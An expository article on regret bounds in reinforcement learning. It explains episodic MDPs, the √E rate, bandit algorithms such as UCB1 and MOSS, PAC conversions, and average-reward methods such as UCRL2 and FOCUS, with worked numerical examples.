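# Regret bounds in reinforcement learning and the 1/√E cost of exploration

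## What regret measures in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and the method is now a standard step in fine-tuning large language models.

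An agent that does not yet know which actions are good will take some bad ones and lose the reward that better ones would have earned. Regret is the usual measure of that loss. The central result is that total regret over E rounds of training grows like √E, so the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√E, and no learning method achieves a better rate on the hardest problems.

Regret is a measure for online learning, where the agent's own actions produce the data it learns from. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this setting from two others. In one, a simulator lets the agent sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state. In the other, the agent learns from a fixed set of past records and cannot try anything new. In online learning, every experiment takes up a round in which the agent could have been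 collecting reward.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions available in each state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, each episode lasts H steps, after which the environment returns to a starting state. The probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode, but they stay the same from one episode to the next. The agent does not know them at the start.

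Jamieson's University of Washington lecture, *Online Reinforcement Learning*, uses a combination lock as an example. A small version has three wheels with four digits each. At each step the agent sets one wheel. The right digit moves it to the next wheel, and a wrong digit jams the lock until the episode ends. Setting all three wheels correctly earns a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. The lock therefore has four states (one for each wheel and one for "jammed"), four actions and three steps per episode.

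A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can change from step to step and can involve randomness. A policy's value from a given state is the total reward it is expected to collect from there to the end of the episode. On the lock, a policy that picks every digit at random has a value of 1/64 from the start, because it needs three correct guesses in a row. From the third wheel, the same policy has a value of 1/4. The policy that uses the right combination has a value of 1. No policy can do better, so 1 is the optimal value, written V*. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) note in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that a policy using only the current state and the step number can achieve the highest possible value, even when compared with policies that use the whole history.

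### Exploring, exploiting and counting the loss

In a slightly different version of the lock, one of the wrong digits on the first wheel gives a reward of 0.2 before the lock jams. An agent that stumbles on this digit early faces the central choice of the subject. It can exploit what it has learned by taking the action that looks best so far, and collect 0.2 in every episode. Or it can explore by trying an action whose result it does not know, and probably collect nothing in that episode.

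Cumulative regret puts both ways of going wrong on one scale. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π from the start of an episode, and π₁, π₂, …, π_E for the policies the agent uses in its E episodes. Then

Regret(E) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_E)).

Each bracket is the value the agent gave up in one episode by not using the best policy. It can't be negative, because V* is the highest value any policy can achieve. Average regret is the sum divided by E. Regret is defined by expected reward, so an agent that opens the lock by a lucky guess still incurs the regret of a guessing policy for that episode.

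An agent that settles for the 0.2 reward gives up 0.8 every episode, so its regret after 1,000 episodes is 800, and its average regret stays at 0.8 however long it trains. An agent that explores systematically can see which wheel it has reached, so each failure rules out one digit on one wheel. With three wrong digits on each of three wheels, it fails at most nine times before it finds the combination, and its cumulative regret never exceeds 9. Pure guessing opens the lock only once in 64 episodes on average, or once in A to the power H episodes for a lock with H wheels and A digits per wheel.

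A learning algorithm should have sublinear regret, meaning that its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its average regret per episode then falls towards zero, as it does for the patient explorer but not for the agent that settles for 0.2.

The lock is an unusually easy problem because it is deterministic. If the right digit sometimes jammed too, a single failure would not rule a digit out, and the agent would have to try each digit many times to learn whether it was wrong or had jammed by chance. The square root comes from this statistical difficulty, which researchers first worked out for the simpler case of slot machines.

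### The standard result, with numbers

Theorists state regret bounds in order notation, which drops constants. A quantity is O(g) if it is at most some fixed constant times g, whatever the size of the problem, and Ω(g) if it is at least some fixed constant times g. Õ(g) also ignores logarithmic factors, which are not always small. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier bounds whose hidden factors go up to the cube of log E, which is about 2,600 at a million episodes.

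The standard result for an episodic MDP is that the best achievable cumulative regret is of order

√(H³SAE),

and dividing by E gives an average regret of order √(H³SA/E).

The bound grows with S and A because more states and actions mean more to learn. A simple way to read the H³ is that the agent has to learn about HSA combinations of step, state and action, and one bad choice can lose up to H, the maximum reward in an episode. Multiplying √(HSAE) by H gives √(H³SAE). If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, there is less to learn and H³ drops to H². Papers that count steps instead of episodes use T = HE, which turns √(H³SAE) into √(H²SAT).

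In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, H³SA is 40,000. We set the constants to one. The total reward in an episode is at most 10.

| Episodes | Cumulative regret | Average regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 |
| 4,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.1 |

At 400 episodes the formula is uninformative, because it gives an average loss of 10 per episode, which is the most an agent could lose even if it collected no reward. At 10,000 episodes the formula gives an average loss of 2, a fifth of the maximum. Reducing the average from 2 to 0.2 takes a hundred times as many episodes, and reducing it to 0.1 takes another three million, since each halving requires four times as many episodes. The total loss keeps growing as the average falls. After four million episodes, the average loss is one twentieth of what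 it was at 10,000, but the agent has given up twenty times as much reward.

These figures show the rate and are not forecasts. The bounds in actual theorems also include constants, often logarithms, and usually a second term, the burn-in, which is much larger than the first when training is short.

### What the bound covers

Cumulative regret is a sum over episodes, so very different histories can have the same regret. A regret of 200,000 over a million episodes could come from losing 0.2 in every episode, or from collecting nothing out of a possible 10 in 20,000 episodes and acting optimally in the rest. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives a medical example, in which regret does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. The paper also shows that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound can keep making mistakes of any size forever,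 as long as they become rare enough.

Bad episodes can also come late in training. A regret bound does not guarantee that the last policy is the best one, though it often is. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger requirement, that the loss in every round t stay below a limit that falls at about the rate 1/√t, which is the fastest any algorithm can achieve in general. Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data show it to be inferior can meet this requirement, but optimistic algorithms, which achieve most of the best regret bounds, cannot. Dann and colleagues had already described a mechanism that causes such late mistakes. Many optimistic algorithms add an allowance for uncertainty that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so they eventually retry every action, however poor.

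The bound is also for the worst MDP of a given size. For the combination lock, with H = 3, S = 4 and A = 4, the formula gives about 20,800 over a million episodes, while the patient explorer's actual regret was at most 9. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to hold for every problem with those dimensions, including noisy ones built to be as confusing as possible. Most problems anyone cares about are probably easier. How much easier depends on the problem's structure, and a good deal of later research is about measuring this.

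Finally, regret compares the agent with the best policy *for the reward as written*. Value sums only the rewards in the MDP, so if the designer's reward leaves out something that matters, such as damage to the lock, an agent can do plenty of damage and still have zero regret. A low regret bound is evidence that the agent learns its task efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the task was the right one or whether the agent collects much reward. If even the best policy collects little, an agent can collect little and have zero regret.

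Dividing learning into episodes assumes that the environment resets after each one, so the agent can lose at most H per episode. If the environment never resets and a mistake can be permanent, the loss from that mistake is no longer limited to H.

### Expected, high-probability and Bayesian regret

The agent's regret is random because its experience depends partly on chance, so there is more than one way to bound it.

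A bound in expectation limits regret averaged over all possible training runs. A high-probability bound keeps regret below some level except with a small probability δ. When that bound fails, the only limit on the agent's loss is H per episode. With δ fixed at 1% and H at 10, these failures can therefore add 0.1 to the expected average regret, however long training continues. In the worked example, that is as much as the entire average regret at four million episodes. Zamir and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to choose a smaller δ when more episodes are planned. Setting δ to 1/E limits the failures' total contribution to expected regret to H, but adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

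A bound on expected regret also implies a high-probability bound, but a crude one. Regret is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds ten times its expected value is at most 10%. An expected regret of 200,000 therefore still allows a 10% chance that regret reaches two million.

Bayesian regret is an average over problems as well as over luck, computed by assuming that the true MDP is drawn from a known probability distribution, the prior. Any worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound, as *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out, since a limit that holds for every problem also holds for their average. The reverse is not true, because an agent can do very badly on rare problems without moving the average much. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the prior to say which problems are rare. *(More)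 Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that the expected regret on any group of problems is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the prior probability of that group. A Bayesian regret of 0.02 per episode is therefore compatible with a loss of 2 per episode on problems to which the prior gives a 1% chance.

### From low regret to a good policy

Often only the final policy matters, not how the agent performs during training. The guarantee for that case is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, after a stated number of episodes, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that before a hospital deploys a treatment policy learned from records, it needs a stated confidence in that particular policy. Steier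 thinks regret suits cases where the agent will run for a long time and occasional mistakes are tolerable.

An algorithm with low regret also gives a PAC guarantee. Suppose it runs for E episodes, keeps all E policies, and returns one chosen uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the sum of all the shortfalls divided by E, which is the average regret. Bringing the bound on this average, √(H³SA/E), down to ε takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. In the worked example, an expected error of 0.1 takes 40,000/0.01, or four million, episodes, which matches the last row of the table.

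The bound covers only the average, so it supports picking at random, even though the agent has presumably improved over time.

An expected error of 0.1 still leaves a fair chance of a larger one. By Markov's inequality, 99% confidence that a single randomly picked policy is within 0.1 of the best would require an average regret of 0.001, which takes 40 billion episodes in the example. Jamieson gives a method that needs far fewer. It trains until the average regret is 0.05, which takes 16 million episodes, and then picks a policy at random. That policy is within 0.1 of the best at least half the time. If the procedure is repeated independently seven times, the chance that all seven picks are more than 0.1 from the best is at most 1 in 128. The method then tests each pick by running it for a while and returns the one that scores best. The total is 112 million episodes, plus the testing and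 a small allowance for errors in the test scores.

The conversion works for worst-case bounds in episodic problems but is less dependable elsewhere. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns against applying it to the sharper regret bounds specific to a single MDP, because the resulting episode count can be lower than any PAC algorithm can achieve. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) finds that it does not carry over directly to problems where the agent acts in one long run without resets.

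### Why a PAC guarantee does not bound regret

A PAC guarantee does not limit what the agent does before it returns its policy. The agent may deliberately take terrible actions for four million episodes if those actions are informative. If each episode loses up to 10, the total regret could be up to 40 million, compared with 400,000 for an algorithm with the standard regret bound.

A policy within ε of the best may also lose nearly ε in every episode after it is deployed, so with a fixed ε the total loss can still grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues observe that many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they have a good enough policy.

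One could choose ε to suit the length of training. Suppose the agent learns for H³SA/ε² episodes, losing up to H in each, and then uses the returned policy for the rest of the E episodes, losing up to ε in each. Reducing ε lowers the loss per episode in the second phase but makes the first phase longer. The total regret is lowest when ε shrinks like the cube root of 1/E, and it then grows like E^(2/3). For a million episodes of the worked example, this gives an average regret of about 1.4, compared with 0.2 from the standard bound, and the ratio between the two grows with longer training. Dann and colleagues proved that E^(2/3) is the best rate one can derive from a PAC bound of this form alone.

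They also found that sublinear regret conflicts with a second sense of PAC used in some of the literature, in which the agent, with high probability, makes only a finite number of mistakes larger than ε over its entire life. No algorithm can satisfy this on every problem and also keep its expected regret sublinear forever. Suppose the first of two slot machines pays slightly more on average. To make only finitely many mistakes, the agent must eventually stop playing the second. But if the second machine were in fact the better one, a bad start could, with some small probability, produce the same early results, and the agent would still stop playing it. From then on it would lose a little in every round. To keep expected regret sublinear on both problems, the agent has to keep trying both machines forever, so its mistakes never end. The random-pick conversion avoids this conflict because it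 yields a single good policy and doesn't limit how many mistakes the agent would make if it carried on.

"Unifying PAC and Regret: Uniform PAC Bounds for Episodic Reinforcement Learning" proposes uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every level of ε at once, whereas ordinary PAC fixes one level in advance. This guarantee makes the agent's policies converge to the best one and gives regret of order √E with high probability. It does not guarantee sublinear expected regret, because with probability up to δ the agent may discard the better option for good, as in the slot machine example.

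## Bandits and the first bounds for Markov decision processes, 1985 to 2010

The multi-armed bandit is an MDP with one state and one step per episode. The agent faces A slot machines, or arms, and each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with its own fixed average. In each of E rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its choice doesn't affect the rewards available later, so it has nothing to plan and the only difficulty is finding the best arm. With H = S = 1, the standard bound √(H³SAE) becomes √(AE).

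*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of bandits to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes the statistician's 1952 solution for two arms. The agent pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, except in a sparse but infinite set of rounds fixed in advance, when it pulls the arm it has tried less. Its average reward approaches that of the better arm, so its regret is sublinear.

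Robbins's result did not include a rate. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, point out that the best spacing of the forced trials depends on the arms' true averages, which the agent does not know. They also call the clinical trial "a more worthy setting" for the problem than gambling. In a trial, the arms are treatments and each pull is a patient. Regret is then the number of patients who did worse because the doctors were still learning.

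In a bandit, an arm's gap is the difference between its average reward and the best arm's. Each pull of an inferior arm adds its gap to the regret, so total regret is the sum over all arms of the gap times the number of times the agent pulls that arm.

### Exploring first and committing afterwards

The simplest strategy, explore-then-commit, tries every arm N times and then pulls the arm with the highest average reward for the rest of the run. With two arms, the agent loses at most N during exploration, because it pulls the worse arm N times and loses at most 1 each time. An average of N rewards is typically off by about 1/√N, so the agent is likely to pick the wrong arm only if the two arms are within about 1/√N of each other. If it does pick the wrong arm, it loses up to E/√N over the remaining rounds.

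The two losses are equal when N is E^(2/3), and each is then about E^(2/3). An agent that first learns a policy with a PAC guarantee and then sticks to it has the same rate. For 10,000 rounds, the agent tries each arm about 464 times, estimates its average to within about 0.046, and loses about 464. For A arms, Slivkins gives the rate as E^(2/3) times the cube root of A log E. The logarithm comes from making it unlikely that any estimated average is much further off than usual.

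This strategy's weakness is that the agent sets N before seeing any data. If the arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, a dozen pulls would be enough to identify the better one, but the agent still pulls the bad arm 464 times and loses about 370 in reward. If the means are 0.50 and 0.46, the agent has roughly a one in nine chance of picking the wrong arm when it stops exploring, and it never corrects that mistake.

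Another option is to keep exploring at random. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, note that regret grows in proportion to E if the agent explores in a constant fraction of rounds. If the fraction falls like 1/t, where t is the number of the round, regret grows only like log E. But to set the fraction correctly, the agent must first know a lower bound on the gap between the two best arms.

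### Upper confidence bounds

Auer and colleagues proposed a rule, UCB1, that needs neither a timetable nor the gap. The agent pulls each arm once. From then on, in round t, it pulls the arm with the highest index, defined as

average reward so far + √(2 log t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The second term is the bonus. An arm can have the highest index because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Each pull shrinks the arm's bonus, so a poor arm soon falls behind. Since log t keeps growing, the agent still returns to it now and then.

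The proof is short. Suppose that in round t the agent pulls an arm with gap Δ that it has already pulled n times. This arm's index must then be at least as high as the best arm's, which can only happen in one of three ways:

- the best arm's average is below its true value by more than its bonus;
- the poor arm's average is above its true value by more than its bonus;
- the gap Δ is smaller than twice the poor arm's bonus.

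Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average strays far from its true value. It shows that misleading averages add fewer than five pulls to the expected total, however long the run. If neither average is misleading, the agent pulls the poor arm only when the gap is smaller than twice the bonus, which is impossible once n reaches 8 log E/Δ². The agent therefore pulls the poor arm at most about 8 log E/Δ² times. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most 8 log E/Δ in total, plus a small constant.

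With two arms and a gap of 0.5, this is about 147 over 10,000 rounds and 221 over a million, so running 100 times as long raises the bound by only about half.

The formula gives very large numbers for small gaps, but an agent that pulls the wrong arm in every round loses only ΔE. The regret of UCB1 therefore cannot exceed the smaller of ΔE and 8 log E/Δ. At a gap of √(8 log E/E), both limits equal √(8E log E). For 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.086 and the limit is about 858. The worst-case rate of UCB1 is thus √(E log E).

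The figure of 858 is larger than the 464 for explore-then-commit only because the 464 leaves out constants and the logarithm. A fair comparison sets the constants to one and keeps the logarithms:

| Two arms | Rate | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | E^(2/3) (log E)^(1/3) | 973 | 24,000 |
| UCB1 | √(E log E) | 303 | 3,700 |
| Lower bound | √E | 100 | 1,000 |

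These rates are a poor guide to which rule does best on a particular problem. Auer and colleagues ran several rules for 100,000 rounds on seven problems with two or ten arms. Random exploration at a falling rate nearly always did best when they tuned it to the problem, but its performance dropped quickly when they tuned it badly. A variant of UCB1 that also estimates how much each arm's rewards vary did about as well in most cases without such tuning, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

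### Why no algorithm can beat the square root

The lower bound comes from a two-armed bandit problem that is nearly impossible to solve in time. Each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and a coin toss decides which arm is better. The better arm gives 1 with probability 0.505 and the other with probability 0.495, so the gap Δ is 0.01. The agent knows all of this except the result of the toss.

Each pull gives the agent one vote on which arm is better. A payout from arm 1 or a failure of arm 2 is a vote for arm 1, and the opposite results are votes for arm 2. The vote is correct with probability 0.505 whichever arm the agent pulls, so its choice of arm does not affect how fast it learns. The best it can do in each round is therefore to pull the arm with more votes.

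After t pulls, the correct side's expected number of votes exceeds half the total by tΔ/2. The standard deviation of that number is about √t/2, so the excess is about Δ√t standard deviations, which reaches one when t is about 1/Δ². This is why telling apart two arms that differ by Δ is said to take about 1/Δ² pulls. Here 1/Δ² is 10,000, the length of the entire run. The majority is wrong 46% of the time after 100 pulls, 31% after 2,500, and 16% at the end.

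Each wrong choice loses 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.01 times the chance of being wrong in each round, added up over 10,000 rounds, which is about 26. An agent that guessed every time would lose 50, and one that was always wrong would lose 100. The 26 is an average over the two possible results of the coin flip, so every algorithm must lose at least about 26 in one of them.

The same calculation works for a run of any length. With a gap of 1/√E, the loss is about 0.26 × √E. More computing power does not reduce this loss, because the data contain too little information. Ignoring constants, a loss of order 100 is unavoidable in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 464 for explore-then-commit.

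Other gaps produce less regret. With a gap of 0.1, the agent would be fairly sure of the answer within a few hundred pulls and would lose about 5 in total. With a gap of 0.001, it would learn almost nothing in 10,000 rounds, but would again lose about 5, out of a possible 10. Regret is highest when the gap is slightly too small to detect in the time available. The worst case for total regret is therefore a near-tie, even though the agent loses very little per round (0.0026 on average in the example).

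With A arms, one slightly better than the rest, the agent must divide its E rounds among them and can pull each arm only about E/A times. The smallest gap it can detect rises to about √(A/E), and missing a gap of that size for E rounds leads to a regret of about √(AE). Auer and others proved in 1995 that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least √(AE)/20. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is only about 7, because the constant from the general proof is somewhat loose.

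### The logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins

In the coin-toss problem with a gap of 0.1, the loss stays near 5 however long the run lasts, because the agent learns about both arms from each result. In an ordinary bandit, such as the two slot machines earlier, the agent learns only about the arm it pulls, so it must keep trying both, and its regret never stops growing. Lai and Robbins worked out the slowest rate at which this regret can grow.

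Their theorem applies to rules that do reasonably well on every problem, meaning that for any fixed set of arms, regret grows more slowly than any positive power of E. In a long run, such a rule must pull each inferior arm at least about (log E)/I times, where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the inferior arm's rewards and the best arm's. This divergence measures how much evidence an average pull of the inferior arm gives that it is worse than the best arm. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows that, for arms that pay either 1 or 0, I is at least 2Δ², and at most 4Δ² if the best arm pays half the time. The required number of pulls is therefore of order (log E)/Δ², the 1/Δ² from the coin-toss problem multiplied by log E.

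For two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, I is about 0.02. Over 10,000 rounds, the theorem's formula gives about 457 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of 46. Over a million rounds, it gives 686 pulls and a regret of 69.

The proof makes the slot-machine argument quantitative by comparing the real problem with an altered one in which the inferior arm is slightly better than all the others. A good rule must pull this arm almost all the time in the altered problem, so the probability that it pulls the arm only a few times in E rounds must be roughly 1/E. The agent can tell the two problems apart only by pulling the arm. After n pulls, the probability of what it has seen typically differs between the two problems by a factor of about e^(nI). If n is smaller than (log E)/I, this factor is smaller than E, so pulling the arm that few times, which has a probability of about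 1/E in the altered problem, must be unlikely in the real one too.

This is consistent with the square-root bound, which fixes the length of the run and then picks the hardest arms for that length. Lai and Robbins instead fix the arms and then let the run grow, so the constant in front of log E can depend on the arms. With a gap of 0.01 between arms that pay about half the time, their formula gives a regret of about 460 at 10,000 rounds, but even an agent that always picks the worse arm loses only 100. The formula describes the regret only in runs much longer than 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap. For every run length there is some problem, with a gap near 1/√E, on which the regret has not yet begun to grow logarithmically. The √E curve is made up of the losses on these different problems, and no single bandit forces an agent's regret to follow it forever.

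Lai and Robbins also built rules that match their lower bound exactly in the long run, and these rules already used upper confidence bounds. According to Auer and colleagues, the indices that the rules rely on are generally hard to compute, and the guarantee covers only certain families of reward distributions. UCB1 is easy to compute and its guarantee holds after any number of rounds, but its bound allows at least 16 times as many pulls of an inferior arm as the lower bound requires. A more complicated version, UCB2, removes nearly all of this excess for the hardest reward distributions.

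### Removing the logarithm from the worst case

With A arms, the worst-case guarantee for UCB1 is of order √(AE log E), while the lower bound is of order √(AE). In 2009 Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, closed this gap with a rule called MOSS, for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case". It works like UCB1 but changes the bonus to

√(log(E/(An)) / n),

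and sets it to zero once n is larger than E/A.

In UCB1 the logarithm is log t however often the agent has pulled the arm, whereas in MOSS it shrinks with every pull and reaches zero after E/A pulls. On the hardest problems the gaps are about √(A/E), and the agent needs about E/A pulls to judge each arm. By then the logarithm has disappeared, so it does not increase the worst-case rate. A clearly inferior arm still gets a bonus with a large logarithm, but the agent pulls it so few times that this adds little regret.

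A smaller bonus makes the best arm more likely to look worse than it is. The chance that its index ever falls Δ below its true average is of order A/(EΔ²). If this happens, the regret can grow by Δ in each of E rounds, so the possibility adds about A/Δ to the expected regret. This is at most √(AE) when the gap Δ is at least √(A/E), and smaller gaps can add no more than √(AE) over E rounds.

Audibert and Bubeck proved that the regret of MOSS is at most 49√(AE), and state that a more careful proof reduces the 49 to 5.7. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the smaller constant gives a bound of 806, only slightly below UCB1's 858. MOSS's advantage grows only with the square root of log E, so removing the logarithm matters more for the theory than for runs of ordinary length.

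MOSS also has drawbacks. The agent must know E in advance, or restart with a larger guess each time the run exceeds the last guess. The regret bound for fixed gaps contains an extra factor of A, and Audibert and Bubeck expect UCB1 to do better when the gaps are fixed and the run is very long. In the worst case, though, no better proof can remove the extra logarithm from UCB1's bound, according to a 2021 result by Kalvit and Zeevi. Zamir and colleagues cite this result in *Closing the Log Gap*, which extends MOSS-style bonuses to episodic MDPs.

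Audibert and Bubeck's paper also gives an algorithm with regret of order √(AE) when the arms have no fixed averages and an adversary chooses the rewards, provided that regret is measured against the best single arm.

### Many states and no reset

A bad pull in a bandit loses at most 1 unit of reward, and the next round starts afresh. In an MDP without resets, a bad action can also leave the agent in a bad state, from which it may take many steps to recover. There are no episodes over which to measure value, so theorists use ρ*, the best long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve. The average-reward regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the reward the agent has collected.

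Two algorithms from 2002, E³ by Kearns and Singh and R-max by Brafman and Tennenholtz, already had PAC guarantees for this setting. With high probability, the agent's average reward comes within ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what these guarantees imply for regret. The number of steps grows like 1/ε³, so after T steps the average reward is within about T^(−1/3) of the best, which gives a regret bound of about T^(2/3) at best.

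Both algorithms also need to know the mixing time, which is how long the optimal policy's average reward takes to approach its long-run value. Without this knowledge, an agent can try increasingly large guesses, but it cannot tell when to stop, and the guarantee becomes exponential in the true mixing time.

Jaksch and colleagues measured the difficulty of moving between states in an MDP by its diameter, D. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and the diameter is the largest such average over all pairs of states. If the combination lock never resets but a jammed lock frees itself after about 50 steps, the diameter is a little over 50, because getting from "jammed" to the last wheel means waiting for the lock to free itself and then setting the other wheels.

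### How UCRL2 plans

Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies the idea of an upper confidence bound to a whole MDP. It repeats four steps:

1. From its records, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state.
2. It considers every MDP that is statistically plausible given these estimates. After n tries of an action, the plausible rewards lie within about 1/√n of the estimate, and the plausible transition probabilities within a total of about √(S/n), ignoring logarithms.
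3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, together with a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows this policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, and then returns to the first step.

There are infinitely many plausible MDPs, but the agent can search over them with a small change to ordinary planning. It repeatedly computes how much reward it can expect from each state, looking one step further ahead each time. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the data allow towards the most valuable next state and takes it away from the least valuable ones. Jaksch and colleagues call this extended value iteration.

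The doubling rule limits how often the agent changes its plan. Without resets, a plan may take many steps to yield its rewards, and each change can waste up to about D steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the rule allows about 700 changes.

The regret bound follows from this optimism. With high probability, the true MDP is among the plausible ones, so the average reward the agent expects is at least about ρ*. Its shortfall from ρ* is then at most the amount by which it overestimated its own policy. This overestimate comes mainly from errors in the transition probabilities, which total about √(S/n). The effect of these errors depends on how much better some states are than others. That difference is at most D, because the agent can move from the worse state to the better one in D steps and lose at most D in reward.

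The loss on the nth use of an action in a given state is therefore about D√(S/n). The sum of 1/√n over N uses is about 2√N. The total over all SA combinations is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly, and it is then of order √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives DS√(AT). The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

34 × DS√(AT log(T/δ)).

### The lower bound and the role of the diameter

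Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). Their construction is a bandit inside an MDP. Every action earns 0 in a poor state and 1 in a rich state. At each step the agent moves to the other state with probability about 4/D, except that one action in the poor state raises this probability by a small ε. The full MDP has many copies of this pair of states, and only one copy has the special action.

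The agent has to find one special action among roughly SA candidates, and it can try each about T/(SA) times. Actions lead to the rich state with a probability of only about 1/D, and the special action raises this probability by ε. Detecting the increase takes about 1/(Dε²) tries, so an ε of about √(SA/(DT)) goes unnoticed. Each visit to the rich state lasts about D steps, so an agent that misses the special action loses about εD in reward per step, which adds up to √(DSAT) over T steps.

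The two bounds grow at the same rate in T, but their orders differ by a factor of √(DS), and their constants differ greatly. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 50 and δ at 1%, the upper bound is larger than T itself until about 86 billion steps. Before then it is uninformative, since an agent can't lose more than 1 per step. At that point the lower bound is about 311,000.

If the diameter is infinite, the upper bound is infinite too. This happens when the agent can never reach some state, or when it can enter a state and never get back (a trap). Jaksch and colleagues show that even an unreachable state misleads UCRL2. Because the agent has never seen the state, it assumes that the state gives the maximum reward and that every action has a tiny chance of leading there. It keeps planning to reach that state and fails to find the best policy.

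Even if the diameter is finite, no algorithm can guarantee in advance that its average loss will be small after a given number of steps without some limit on the diameter or a similar quantity. The lower bound holds for diameters up to T/(SA), where √(DSAT) equals T. So for any long run, there is an MDP with a finite diameter on which the agent loses at least 1.5% of T.

### From the diameter to the bias span

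The diameter often overstates the difficulty. Suppose a building has a storeroom with nothing useful in it that takes 1,000 steps to reach and 5 steps to leave. The diameter is at least 1,000, but an agent that starts in the storeroom is at most about 5 steps' reward worse off than one that starts elsewhere. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL algorithm (2009) has a regret bound based on this smaller number, the bias span. The bias span is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under the best policy. It is never larger than the diameter, and it can stay finite when some states are unreachable.

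REGAL required an upper limit on the bias span in advance, and nobody had an efficient way to run it. In 2019 Zhang and Ji's EBF algorithm reached the best possible rate, √(span × SAT) up to logarithmic factors, but had the same two drawbacks. Boone and Zhang removed both with PMEVI-DT, presented in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024). The algorithm estimates from the data how much better some states are than others, and uses those estimates to rule out overly optimistic models during extended value iteration.

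The remaining problem was the burn-in, the number of steps an algorithm needs before its guarantee reaches the optimal rate. It is extremely long for PMEVI-DT. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares the burn-in of each algorithm. The last column below applies the paper's formulas to a problem with 10 states, 10 actions and a bias span of 5, leaving out constants and logarithms.

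| Algorithm | Regret | Must know the span | Efficient to compute | Steps to reach the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| REGAL | span × S√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| EBF | √(span × SAT) | yes | no | about 10¹⁷ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span × SAT) | no | yes | about 10⁶⁷ |
| FOCUS | √(span × SAT) | no | yes | 250,000 |
| FOCUS, span known | √(span × SAT) | yes | yes | 50,000 |

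FOCUS, introduced by Zamir, Zurek and Chen, adds a bonus directly to its estimate of each action's value, as UCB1 does, rather than searching through plausible MDPs. It discounts future rewards very slightly so that the calculation converges. It also caps how far apart the estimated values of different states can be. If the agent knows the bias span, it can set this cap correctly from the start. If not, it uses a cap that grows with the length of the run.

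Zamir and colleagues prove that, without knowing the bias span, no algorithm can guarantee a burn-in term in its regret that grows more slowly than the square of the span. An algorithm that knows the span can keep this term proportional to it. The difference matters mainly early on, because the optimal rate for long runs is the same in both cases. They also show that the √T term depends on how random the environment is. If every action has only one possible outcome and the agent knows the bias span, the regret hardly grows with T.

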